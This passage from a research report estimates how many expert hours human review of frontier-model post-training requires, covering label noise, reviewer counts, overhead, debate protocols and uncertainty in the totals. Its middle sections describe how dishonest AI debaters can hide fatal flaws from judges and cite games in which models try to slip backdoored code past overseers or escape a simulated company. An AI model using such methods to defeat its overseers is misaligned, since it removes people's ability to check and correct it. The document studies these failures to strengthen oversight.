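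This gap may widen as models improve. In *TS-Skill* (2026), six to ten experts decided whether to accept each model-written question about time-series data. The share of questions that at least 80% of the experts accepted rose from 87.9% for a small model to 97.1% for GPT-5.4, while a chance-corrected measure of their agreement fell. When experts compare pieces of work instead, raw agreement also falls as models improve. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

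Estimating reviewers' accuracy from how often they agree requires an assumption about shared errors. If two reviewers are each right with probability *p* and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 70.8% then implies that each is right about 82% of the time†. If every reviewer is wrong on the same 10% of outputs, the same agreement implies that each is right about 72% of the time†. Ties make both estimates approximate, but the estimates suggest that the 80% assumption is plausible.

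GDPval's graders also considered style and relevance, on which two good professionals can disagree without either being wrong. Averaging over such differences can take a very large number of raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for comparing AI systems rose from 9 to 20 on toxicity ratings, and from 40 to 100 on another dataset, once the analysis allowed for how individual raters behave. At four hours per review, no developer could collect that many reviews for thousands of outputs, so somebody has to choose a standard and train the experts to apply it.

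### A second review or a new output

The hours for a second review could instead go to a first review of another output. Sheng and colleagues tested this choice on 12 standard datasets. They gave some examples wrong labels at random and trained a simple classifier on them. When labels were right 60% of the time and the classifier already had 100 examples, relabelling those examples improved it more than adding new ones. When labels were right 80% of the time and it had 50 examples, adding new examples improved it more. Relabelling tends to be worthwhile when the labels are poor and the classifier has stopped gaining much from extra examples.

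Later work reached similar conclusions. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found in *Quantity vs Quality* that relabelling matters more as the error rate rises. Khetan (2017) proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer repeatedly when the labellers' quality exceeds a threshold.

Suppose reviewers who are right 80% of the time check for over-optimization by comparing a model's newer version with an older one, and the newer version is truly worse in 55% of comparisons. Because reviewers make errors, they will prefer the older version in only 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53% of comparisons. Detecting that preference at two standard errors takes about 1,100 comparisons with one review each, while perfect reviewers would need 400. If two reviewers judge each comparison and a third breaks ties, they will prefer the older version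 in 54%, and the check takes about 640 comparisons but almost 1,500 reviews. Reviewing more comparisons once each therefore takes fewer reviews, provided the errors are independent.

New outputs are also preferable to second reviews because they can be produced and reviewed quickly. Sheng and colleagues assumed that a new example costs at least as much as another label, because someone has to collect the example first, but a model produces a new output in minutes. On the rough split of review time given earlier, an expert who has already read a task can also critique another output for that task in about half the time a second expert would need to review the first output.

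A search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that compares the two uses of an expert's time for a language model, but some experiments bear on it:

- In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers trained on 300,000 comparisons that each had one label, 33.6% of them flipped by simulated noise. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, though less closely. The researchers suspect that it takes more samples for the noise to average out.
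- For a search model in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a fixed number of labels improved the top results more when spread over more queries. The extra labels for each query were on different passages, so this was not a test of repeat reviews.
- Quantity alone did little in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), where adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a reward model's data barely improved it, while curated pairs brought steady gains.

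The effect of label errors also depends on the type of reward model. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), researchers trained reward models on labels with error rates from 5% to 38%, a range they consider realistic for human annotators. The usual kind did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but a simpler classifier's performance fell less as errors rose. Switching to the classifier takes no expert hours.

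A developer can also save second reviews for the outputs that need them most. Sheng and colleagues got the best results by relabelling examples where the existing labels conflicted and the classifier was unsure. With labels right 60% of the time, this gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly. For expert review, a developer could request a second review when the expert's score differs greatly from the proxy grader's. Second reviews also make sense where one label has a lot of influence, as with the 10 gradings behind each of Ye and Benton's rubrics.

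### Hours that yield no usable label

Overhead should include only hours not already counted in the other inputs. A third reviewer's time is already in *k*, and checks for over-optimization are already in *N*. That leaves the hours spent testing recruits, training reviewers, calibrating them on outputs whose correct verdict the developer already knows, auditing finished reviews, resolving disputes that a vote can't settle, and doing work that is later discarded.

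Only discarded work has published rates that are close to usable. If a developer discards a share *d* of labels, the wasted hours come to d ÷ (1 − d) of the hours behind the usable ones:

- In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), three lexicographers reviewed each of 363 test items, and 307 survived adjudication. The 56 discarded items add 18%†. The test items were hard ones, so the rate may be high for ordinary work.
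- The expert in BIABench skipped 188 of 1,273 items, which adds 17%† if a skipped item takes as long as a decided one.
- *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a preference dataset in which each comparison has four judgments, two of them from people with a graduate degree in the field. About 26% of the judgments were ties, which the researchers left out of training. That adds 36%†. A written critique of two equally good outputs can still teach a grader something, so a developer who collects critiques would waste less.

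The hours spent recruiting experts are not public. Patwardhan and colleagues selected fewer than 10% of applicants to write GDPval's tasks, and required each expert to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, but they don't report how long any of this took. There are also no independent sources for the share of paid hours that goes to training, calibration or audits. The vendors who recruit and manage experts have those records, so any figure will probably come from a company that sells the service. An estimator would need to know whether it is a share of review hours or of all paid hours.

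Recruiting and training happen once per expert, so their share of the total hours falls the longer each expert stays. The table adds up the items for an expert who reviews for 200 hours and for one who reviews for 40. The discard rates come from the dictionary study and the preference dataset, and the assumption of ten applicants per hire follows from GDPval's selection rate. The other figures are guesses.

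| Item | Assumption | 200 hours of review | 40 hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting tests | An expert spends 30 minutes on each of ten applicants | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Training | 8 hours | 4% | 20% |
| Calibration | One known item for every 20 reviews, or every 10 | 5% | 10% |
| Audits | A senior expert repeats one review in 20, or one in 10 | 5% | 10% |
| Adjudication | Discussion of the hardest disputes | 3% | 5% |
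| Discarded work | 15% of labels, or 26% | 18%† | 36%† |
| Total | | About 38% | About 94% |

### Values for k and o

The low value for *k* is 1. It suits a developer that has plenty of outputs to label and whose reviewers make mostly independent errors, because an extra review then helps more on a new output than on one already reviewed.

The central value of *k* is 2.3 reviewers per label, for two reviewers and a third when they disagree. Single reviews are often more efficient, but *k* is set higher because human reviewers will be noisier than the simulated expert in the experiments behind the central value of *N*. Reviewers who are 80% accurate need about 2.8 times as many single reviews to measure a preference as precisely as perfect reviewers would. The total is similar whether a developer uses the extra hours for second opinions or for more outputs, so an estimator should raise *k*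 or *N* to allow for noise, but not both.

The high value is 5. It fits questions on which each reviewer is right about two-thirds of the time, or tasks that need a specialist from each of several fields. Five reviewers who are each right two-thirds of the time, and who share errors on 10% of outputs, reach about 80% accuracy together. More reviewers could raise that towards the 90% limit set by the shared errors, but each one adds another review to every label. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, using more than five raises accuracy by only about one percentage point.

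A reasonable low value for the overhead, *o*, is 0.1, for a permanent team that needs little new training and discards little. *ACT as Human* (2025) weakly supports this value. In that study, people checked labels that a model had assigned with low confidence, and adding 10% to the checking budget nearly closed the gap in performance on four of six datasets. The central value is 0.4, from the 200-hour column of the table, and the high value is 1, from the 40-hour column. Together, *k* and *o* multiply the hours for one review per label by 1.1 in the low case, 3.2 in the central case and 10 in the high case.

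## Whether more review time produces a correct label

The estimates so far assume that an expert who spends *t* hours on an output reaches the right verdict, apart from mistakes that another reviewer would correct. Whether that holds depends on the output:

- *Slow to judge.* An expert working alone gets the verdict right, given enough hours. A lawyer who reads a 300-page contract line by line will find the two clauses that contradict each other.
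- *Judgeable only with help.* An expert working alone would probably miss the flaw, but can confirm it once somebody points to it. A code reviewer may never think to ask which version of a library the live server runs, yet can check in a minute.
- *Unjudgeable.* No expert gets a reliable verdict, with or without the help now available.

If experts cannot judge an output, spending more hours on it does not produce a correct label. An estimate that assigns such outputs a large review time *t* wrongly implies that experts could label them correctly given enough time.

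The best direct test of extra time is in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), where people looked for errors in AI-made video advertisements, sometimes with the findings of AI checkers on screen. Unaided reviewers marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average, while the majority verdict of aided reviewers was "wrong" in 58%. Unaided reviewers who took at least 4.1 minutes, the median time of an aided review, marked 35%, against 65% for the aided majority on the same ads. This was an exploratory check on 60 short ads, and the aided majority may have marked too many scenes as wrong because it had seen the checkers' findings. But if the majority was roughly right, more time alone would not have helped unaided reviewers catch most of the errors they missed.

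### How many outputs are only slow to judge

Shlegeris expects early transformative models to produce mostly outputs that are slow to judge, so he treats the budget per action as the constraint. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* compares future researchers to people looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), who can find them but take so long on each one that they can't quickly test ideas.

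Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They see nothing in current methods that would keep AI systems from surpassing human ability. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale. Their example is a person trying to rate one move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. They therefore don't plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

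The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different models. Shlegeris is writing about systems not much smarter than people, while the DeepMind plan has to cover systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of work. Speed and scale are also a different problem from capability. If a model produces a million ordinary code changes, reviewing them all is too expensive, and a larger budget would fix that. But if a single change rests on ideas no reviewer has, reviewers might be unable to judge it at any budget. An estimator can reasonably assume that reviewers can judge most outputs, if slowly, when the model is slightly below expert level, but needs to justify that assumption when the model is well above it.

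### How debate could shorten a review

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an output in front of a human judge and the developer rewards the winner. Each system is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge only has to settle one small dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how two AI systems might debate a large code change before a judge. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live server runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check the version number, which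 takes minutes and doesn't require reading the change.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that something like this can work in general. In its simplest protocol, one system writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the reasoning is, and the honest system can win without doing much more work than the task took. In the formula *t* = *c* × *T*^*b*, this would make *b* zero. If the disputed step takes half an hour to check, a debate would need half an hour of review for a task of any length, compared with 35 hours for a 128-hour task using *b* = 1 and the GDPval fraction.

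The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- A person who read the whole argument with great care would have judged it correctly. The result therefore covers outputs that are slow to judge, and it makes them cheaper. It leaves unjudgeable outputs where they were.
- The judge answers the small question reliably. The proof allows human answers to vary at random, but what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions is left open.
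- The debating systems can predict how people would answer.
- The first system writes out the full argument. For code, that means documenting how and why every piece works.

Random variation in human answers can add many hours to a review. Suppose the task is to review studies of caffeine and learning, and the two sides disagree about whether one study has a serious flaw. The first system predicts that 75% of people would call it flawed, and the judge's side has to check whether that is about right. Measuring the share to within ten percentage points, at two standard errors, takes about 75 people. At ten minutes each, that is 12.5 hours, about three times the central value of 4 hours for an ordinary review, because debate has raised *k* while cutting *t*.

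The number of judgments also grows with the square of *K*, which measures how much the final answer can change when human answers to individual steps change slightly. If *K* rises from 1 to 10, the dispute takes a hundred times as many judgments. Even at *K* = 1, the protocol as written in the proof needs about 20 million samples to settle one dispute†. Proofs often use far larger constants than practice needs, and nobody would run the protocol that way, but an estimator shouldn't assume that a "constant" number is small.

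A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows that for a computation of *m* steps the judge needs to read at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits of the debate, or 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion†. All but three of those bits only identify the step in dispute. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the main objection to debate concerns cases where that assumption fails.

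### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where it was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number has smaller factors. The dishonest one picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell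 apart. The dishonest debater built them by repeatedly choosing a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After enough of these, the argument contained several false claims, and neither debater knew which.

The judge then sees a long argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely, and another who says there must be one somewhere. The judge would see almost the same thing if the argument were honest and the attack on it dishonest.

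More review time helps little when a single error can invalidate a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which contains a fatal flaw, and each step takes six minutes to check. A reviewer who checks ten random steps spends an hour and has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. A 50% chance requires checking 500 steps, which takes 50 hours. If at least 100 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, 22 random checks would find an error in a failed argument 90% of the time, in just over two hours. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believe that many important decisions have neither kind of argument.

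### What the newer protocols can rescue

The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation by having the debaters write everything out, but this loses the main advantage of debate, which is that debaters need to explore only a small part of a huge argument. Two later protocols keep that advantage and limit which arguments count.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the second system's task. The first system, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the second, Bob, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. To win, Alice has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is too high or too low. If her argument contains a flaw that neither system can locate, Bob gives her sub-claims low probabilities, she can't show that any of them is too low, and her argument fails.

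The price is that some correct arguments fail too. Suppose a conclusion needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true and Alice can't show that Bob is wrong to put each at 99%. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. The proof therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions don't hinge on tiny changes in the probabilities. Where no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability, so older summaries may state the condition wrongly.)

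*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems with a simpler rule. Bob may either challenge one sub-claim or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and in truth most don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong†, so checking one of the 66 at random catches her about a quarter of the time. If she says 50 of 99, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob can object instead of having to check all 50.

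When sub-claims have their own sub-claims, the chance of catching a lie shrinks at each level. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate catches the lie one time in 64, and a 90% chance of catching it takes about 150 debates†. If an expert spent five minutes on the end of each debate, that would take over 12 hours†. If the debating systems predict human verdicts well enough to search for the lie themselves, the expert may need to judge only the last step.

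Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions. This result is the closest thing to a formal boundary between outputs that can be judged and those that can't. Claims with only fragile arguments can't be judged, even with extra expert hours.

### Debate with real judges

The theorems don't establish whether ordinary people judge debates well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all, on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges picked the right statement 41.3% of the time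 before the debate and 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve with a single AI adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Such a debate is at most 600 words long and takes under three minutes to read†. Judgments based on it are not very accurate, given that guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time. Weighted votes by groups of judges did better, at 65.3%, but each added judge adds hours. These judges were not experts, and an expert reading a debate might do much better.

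The comparison favors debate in one respect. Carro and colleagues assigned the single adviser a side, so it argued for the false statement as often as the true one. The same problem affects some of debate's earlier successes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall gain in accuracy in two studies of simple ways to help human judges. According to the paper, no known public test with human judges had shown an oversight protocol beating a modern frontier model that was free to argue for the answer it believed. Still, an adviser that argues for the wrong answer is a fair stand-in for a model that has learned to please its grader. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that when a single adviser disagreed with what judges of COVID-19 claims already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Debate did better than the adviser in that study too.

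*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic tasks and found that a critic improved their verdicts in three of five model pairings. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable beyond the first critique. If human experts respond in the same way, one written critique from a strong model would help them about as much as a longer debate, and their hours should go to checking it.

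### Oversight across a capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models of different strengths play four games, with each model playing both the overseer and the opponent trying to defeat oversight. They gave every model an Elo score for each role, as in chess, and related those scores to the model's general ability, measured with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers.

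They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger in general ability. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. Oversight could proceed in several stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and they used the number of stages with the highest success rate.

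| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after reading two opposing cases | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, and at this gap the judge does barely better than guessing. The rates fall further against even stronger systems.

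These percentages shouldn't be used in an estimate as the share of outputs an expert can judge. The overseers were AI models, and their opponents were told to defeat them, whereas most training outputs aren't written to defeat an overseer. The figures also come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the games. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest attackers won only slightly more than half the time against the weakest overseers, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. Most importantly, the experiment varied the overseer's capability but not its review time. It supports the DeepMind view that a wider capability gap makes oversight harder, but it can't show how much of the loss an overseer could recover with more time.

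### Stating the judgeable share

An estimate should therefore also include the share *s* of outputs that experts are assumed to be able to judge, and should count hours only for those outputs. It should separately report how many outputs would have no expert label.

If 10,000 outputs each need a 4-hour review and *s* is 0.9, the estimate is 36,000 review hours for 9,000 labels, with 1,000 outputs left unlabeled. Assigning the high value of 32 hours to each of those 1,000 would add 32,000 hours, nearly doubling the total without adding any oversight. It would also hide a risk in training. The proxy grader scores every output, including those that experts can't judge, and nobody can tell when over-optimization begins on those.

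An expert may discover that an output is unjudgeable only after working on it. If experts spent 4 hours on each of the 1,000 unjudgeable outputs before giving up, that would be 4,000 hours, or 11% of the 36,000 hours. These hours belong in the overhead *o* as discarded work, unless the discard rate already includes them.

If experts can judge some outputs only with help, such as a critique or debate, the estimate should state the kind of help, the expert time per label, and the accuracy of the resulting labels. The time per label should include reading the critique or debate.

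Nobody seems to have measured *s* for expert review of frontier models, but a developer could get a rough value by planting flaws in outputs and recording how many the experts find after *t* hours and again after 2*t*. Suppose that some share *s* of the flaws can be found at all, and that experts find those at a steady rate. If they find a fraction *c*₁ by the first point and *c*₂ by the second, then

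***s* = *c*₁² ÷ (2*c*₁ − *c*₂)**

If reviewers find 40% of the planted flaws in two hours and 64% in four, *s*, the share they would eventually find, is 1. If they have found only 56% after four hours, *s* is 0.67, and they would never find a third of the flaws. With 100 flaws, each percentage is uncertain by about ten points, so telling those two results apart would take several hundred flaws. With 300 flaws and four hours on each, the test would take 1,200 expert hours.

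The result would still be too optimistic for a model above expert level, because people can only plant flaws they understand. A stronger model could plant subtler flaws, and repeating the test with increasingly strong models would show how quickly *s* falls.

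## Combining the inputs and testing the result

Suppose a developer wants to post-train one model on work that no program can grade, in several fields, and has no review data of its own. It can use the central value for each input: 10,000 labels, 4 hours per review, 2.3 reviewers per label and 40% overhead. All four are assumptions. The label count comes mostly from experiments in which a stronger model took the place of the expert, the review time is an extrapolation, and the overhead is partly a guess.

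### One estimate from start to finish

1. If one expert reviewed each output, 10,000 labels at 4 hours each would take 40,000 hours.
2. With 2.3 reviewers per label, that becomes 92,000 hours.
3. Overhead of 40% brings it to 128,800 hours.
4. At 2,000 hours a year, the run needs 64.4 person-years.

A fair way to report this is "about 130,000 hours, or 65 person-years". The calculations below keep the unrounded figure so readers can check them.

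The estimate also needs the share of outputs that experts can judge. The 10,000 labels here include only those outputs. The overhead already assumes that the developer discards 15% of labels, so it covers the time experts lose on outputs they can't judge, as long as those and other discarded work together stay below about 15% of outputs. For a model well above expert level, the estimate should state the share that experts can judge separately.

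OpenAI's GDPval is a real project to compare with the worked estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks, and three experts compared each output with a professional's work. In the terms used here, that is 660 labels with k = 3, or 1,980 comparisons per model†. A comparison took over an hour on average, or 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a task. One model therefore took roughly 2,000 to 3,600 hours, and the seven models together took 14,000 to 25,000†, or less if experts ranked several outputs at one sitting. The 92,000 review hours in the worked estimate are about four to seven times the total for this single evaluation.

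### Which inputs the total depends on

Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them changes the total tenfold. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones most likely to be far off. An estimator could easily be wrong about N by a factor of ten. A tenfold error in (1 + o) is less likely, because it would mean that experts waste 13 hours for every hour of review.

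Changing one input at a time to its low or high value, with the others at their central values, gives these totals:

| Input | Low value | Total hours | High value | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per run | 1,000 | 12,880 | 100,000 | 1,288,000 |
| Hours per review | 1 | 32,200 | 32 | 1,030,400 |
| Reviewers per label | 1 | 56,000 | 5 | 280,000 |
| Overhead | 10% | 101,200 | 100% | 184,000 |

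The table doesn't show what happens when several inputs are wrong at once. Multiplying all the low values gives 1,100 hours and multiplying all the high ones gives 32 million. The inputs are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but using these totals is still better than ignoring the ranges altogether.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an example from the search for intelligent life on other planets. Suppose the chance of such life arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints gives one chance in a billion, which implies about 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars and practically no chance of an empty one. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time. Multiplying single values misses this possibility because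 it treats each value as certain.

An estimator can avoid this by giving each input a 90% range and combining the ranges. The usual assumption for quantities that could be wrong by a factor is a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Being three times too high is then as likely as being three times too low. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out that a product of lognormal inputs can be worked out on a desk calculator, with no need for simulation. If input *i* is uncertain by a factor *fᵢ* either way and the inputs are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor *F*, where

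**log F = √[(log f₁)² + (log f₂)² + (log f₃)² + …]**

The low and high values above can serve as rough 90% ranges. They are a factor of 10 above and below the central value for N, about 2.2 for k, and about 1.35 for (1 + o). For t, they are a factor of 4 below and 8 above, so the calculation uses a factor of 6.

| Input | Factor either way | Logarithm (base 10) | Squared | Share of the variance |
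|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 57% |
| t | 6 | 0.778 | 0.606 | 35% |
| k | 2.2 | 0.342 | 0.117 | 7% |
| 1 + o | 1.35 | 0.130 | 0.017 | 1% |
| Total | 21 | 1.319 | 1.740 | 100% |

The squares add up to 1.740, whose square root is 1.319, and 10 to the power of 1.319 is about 21. The 90% range for the total therefore runs from about 6,200 to 2.7 million hours, or from 3 to about 1,300 person-years. Labels and review time account for 92% of the variance, so refining the overhead estimate would do little to narrow the range.

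The factor of 6 for t suits a developer who knows roughly what tasks it will train on. If the tasks are longer than any whose review has been timed, a factor of 10 is more realistic. The total is then uncertain by a factor of 29 in either direction, from about 4,500 to 3.7 million hours, and N and t contribute equally to that uncertainty.

**The average is much higher than the middle.** On a lognormal distribution, half the probability lies below the central value, the median. But the upper half stretches much further, and that pulls the average, or mean, upwards. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, written for engineers by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring of NASA and one of its contractors, gives the formula:

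**mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), with σ = ln(F) ÷ 1.645**

For a factor of 21, σ is about 1.85 and the mean is roughly 710,000 hours, 5.5 times the median. A developer planning one run can reasonably use the median, since the total is as likely to be below it as above it. A company setting one budget for many different projects should use the mean, because a few very large projects will take up most of the hours.

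Estimators who call their figure "the expected number of hours" should check whether it is a mean or a median. If 128,800 hours were the mean, the median would be 23,400. Britton and colleagues recommend treating a single given value as the median by default, because the median then stays the same when the estimator widens the range.

They also warn that experts' ranges are too narrow. Experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles of a quantity tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th. If that were true of all four ranges here, the total would be uncertain by a factor of over 1,600 in either direction, from about 80 hours to more than 200 million. The low end is hard to believe because nobody could check a frontier model's work in several fields in 80 hours. A milder correction seems more sensible, such as assuming that the ranges cover 80% of the probability instead of 90%. The total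 then runs from about 2,600 to 6.3 million hours.

### What to measure first

The variance shares suggest measuring N before t, but they don't show how much a measurement would help. To find out, the estimator can narrow one input's range and recompute the estimate.

| What the developer learns | Factor either way |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 21 |
| The exact overhead | 21 |
| The exact number of reviewers per label | 19 |
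| Hours per review, to within a factor of 2 | 13 |
| Labels per run, to within a factor of 3 | 10 |
| Both of the last two | 4.7 |

With both measurements, the range for the total narrows to between 27,000 and 610,000 hours.

Narrowing the range for t takes far fewer expert hours than narrowing the range for N. The timing exercise described earlier, in which five experts each review ten real outputs, takes 200 expert hours at 4 hours per review, or about 0.16% of the worked estimate. Narrowing N requires training against a proxy grader and seeing how many labels it takes before the experts' scores stop improving, which could use thousands of labels. But a developer can start the run before finishing this experiment, because the run provides the data. After two or three rounds, the developer will know roughly how many labels each round takes and can revise the estimate before most of the hours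 have been used.

### When labels and review time move together

So far the calculation has treated N and t as independent. There are good reasons to think they are correlated, but some suggest a positive correlation and others a negative one.

The negative link between the number of labels (N) and the expert time per label (t) comes from the developer's choices. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* suggests that buying fewer labels and spending more on each may be best for very capable models. A developer who does this will have a low N whenever t is high.

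Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a mathematical reason for the same trade. In this model, a reviewer who compares two outputs has limited attention, and the choice reflects the true difference in quality only as strongly as that attention allows. Call the strength of the reflection β and the true difference δ. The number of labels needed to tell which output is better is then on the order of

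**1 ÷ (β² × δ²)**

Halving β therefore quadruples the number of labels. Whether short reviews save expert time depends on how much β falls when reviewers have less time. Starting from 10,000 labels at 4 hours each, or 40,000 hours for single reviews, cutting the reviews to 2 hours would have these effects:

| Effect of halving the time on β | Labels needed | Hours for single reviews |
|---|---|---|
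| Falls to 50% | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Falls to 71% | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Falls to 90% | 12,300 | 24,700 |

The middle row is the break-even point, where β grows with the square root of review time. If a reviewer needs two hours to understand the task, a shorter review achieves almost nothing, so β falls steeply and cutting review time increases the total hours needed. If most flaws show up in the first hour, short reviews are better. Nobody has measured how β changes with review time for experts reviewing long work.

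The trade also has a limit. Xing shows that when reviewers attend more closely to some pairs than to others, a standard reward model can learn the wrong ranking even though most reviewers chose correctly on every pair. In the example, reviewers clearly see the difference between the middle and worst outputs but barely notice the difference between the best and worst, so the fitted scores rank the middle output first. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct the error. Methods that choose more informative questions don't either, unless they change how much attention reviewers pay.

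The evidence for the model is limited. Human votes between chatbots on Chatbot Arena contained more inconsistent cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than chance would produce, as the model predicts. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgments, people differed sixfold in how sharply their choices followed the true difference. If this sharpness behaves like β, the least attentive person would need 36 times as many labels as the most attentive to settle the same question†. None of these people were professionals reviewing long work. The model also describes choices between two outputs, whereas the worked estimate assumes written critiques.

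Review time and the number of labels are positively linked because harder tasks raise both. If a developer moves from one-day coding tasks to month-long research projects, reviews take longer. The flaws are also harder to find, so each label gives the proxy grader less information and the run needs more labels. Reviewers may disagree more too, which would raise k.

The correlation ρ between the logarithms of N and t runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely they move together. To include it, the estimator adds 2 × ρ × log f_N × log f_t under the square root. The sum under the root then falls from 1.740 to 0.962 if ρ = −0.5, or rises to 2.518 if ρ = +0.5.

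| Correlation between N and t | Factor either way | 90% range for the total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 9.6 | 13,000 to 1.2 million hours |
| 0 | 21 | 6,200 to 2.7 million hours |
| +0.5 | 39 | 3,300 to 5.0 million hours |

The correlation doesn't change the median, which stays at 128,800 in all three rows. The right sign depends on who is estimating. A developer that has already chosen its tasks is mostly deciding how to divide a budget between labels and hours, so a negative correlation fits. An outsider who doesn't know what the tasks will be has to allow for both easy and hard runs, so a positive correlation is safer.

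The variance shares in the earlier table no longer apply once the inputs are correlated. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* defines each input's share as its partial variance divided by the total, assuming the inputs are independent. When N and t are correlated, part of the variance comes from both jointly, and there is no neutral way to divide it between them. Narrowing one input's range and recomputing still shows how much the uncertainty in the result changes.

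### What a budget buys

The estimate can also start from a budget. If a developer spends Hilton's 1% of training costs on alignment, a $1 billion run provides $10 million. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers writing prompts and building financial models at $150 an hour. At that rate, $10 million buys about 67,000 hours.

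With 10,000 labels, 2.3 reviewers per label and 40% overhead, each hour spent per review adds 32,200 expert hours to the total. The budget therefore allows about 2.1 hours per review, roughly half the central value. At the GDPval fraction, an expert could review a task of about eight hours in that time, whichever value of the exponent *b* the estimator uses, but not a week-long task.

To keep 4-hour reviews, it has to cut something else. It could halve the number of labels to about 5,200. Or it could have one expert review every output, which takes 56,000 hours including overhead, and spend the remaining hours on second reviews of about 1,900 outputs. Dropping most of the second reviews is probably the better cut if reviewers' errors are mostly independent.

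| Budget | Hours at $150 | Time per review | Chance that it covers the need |
|---|---|---|---|
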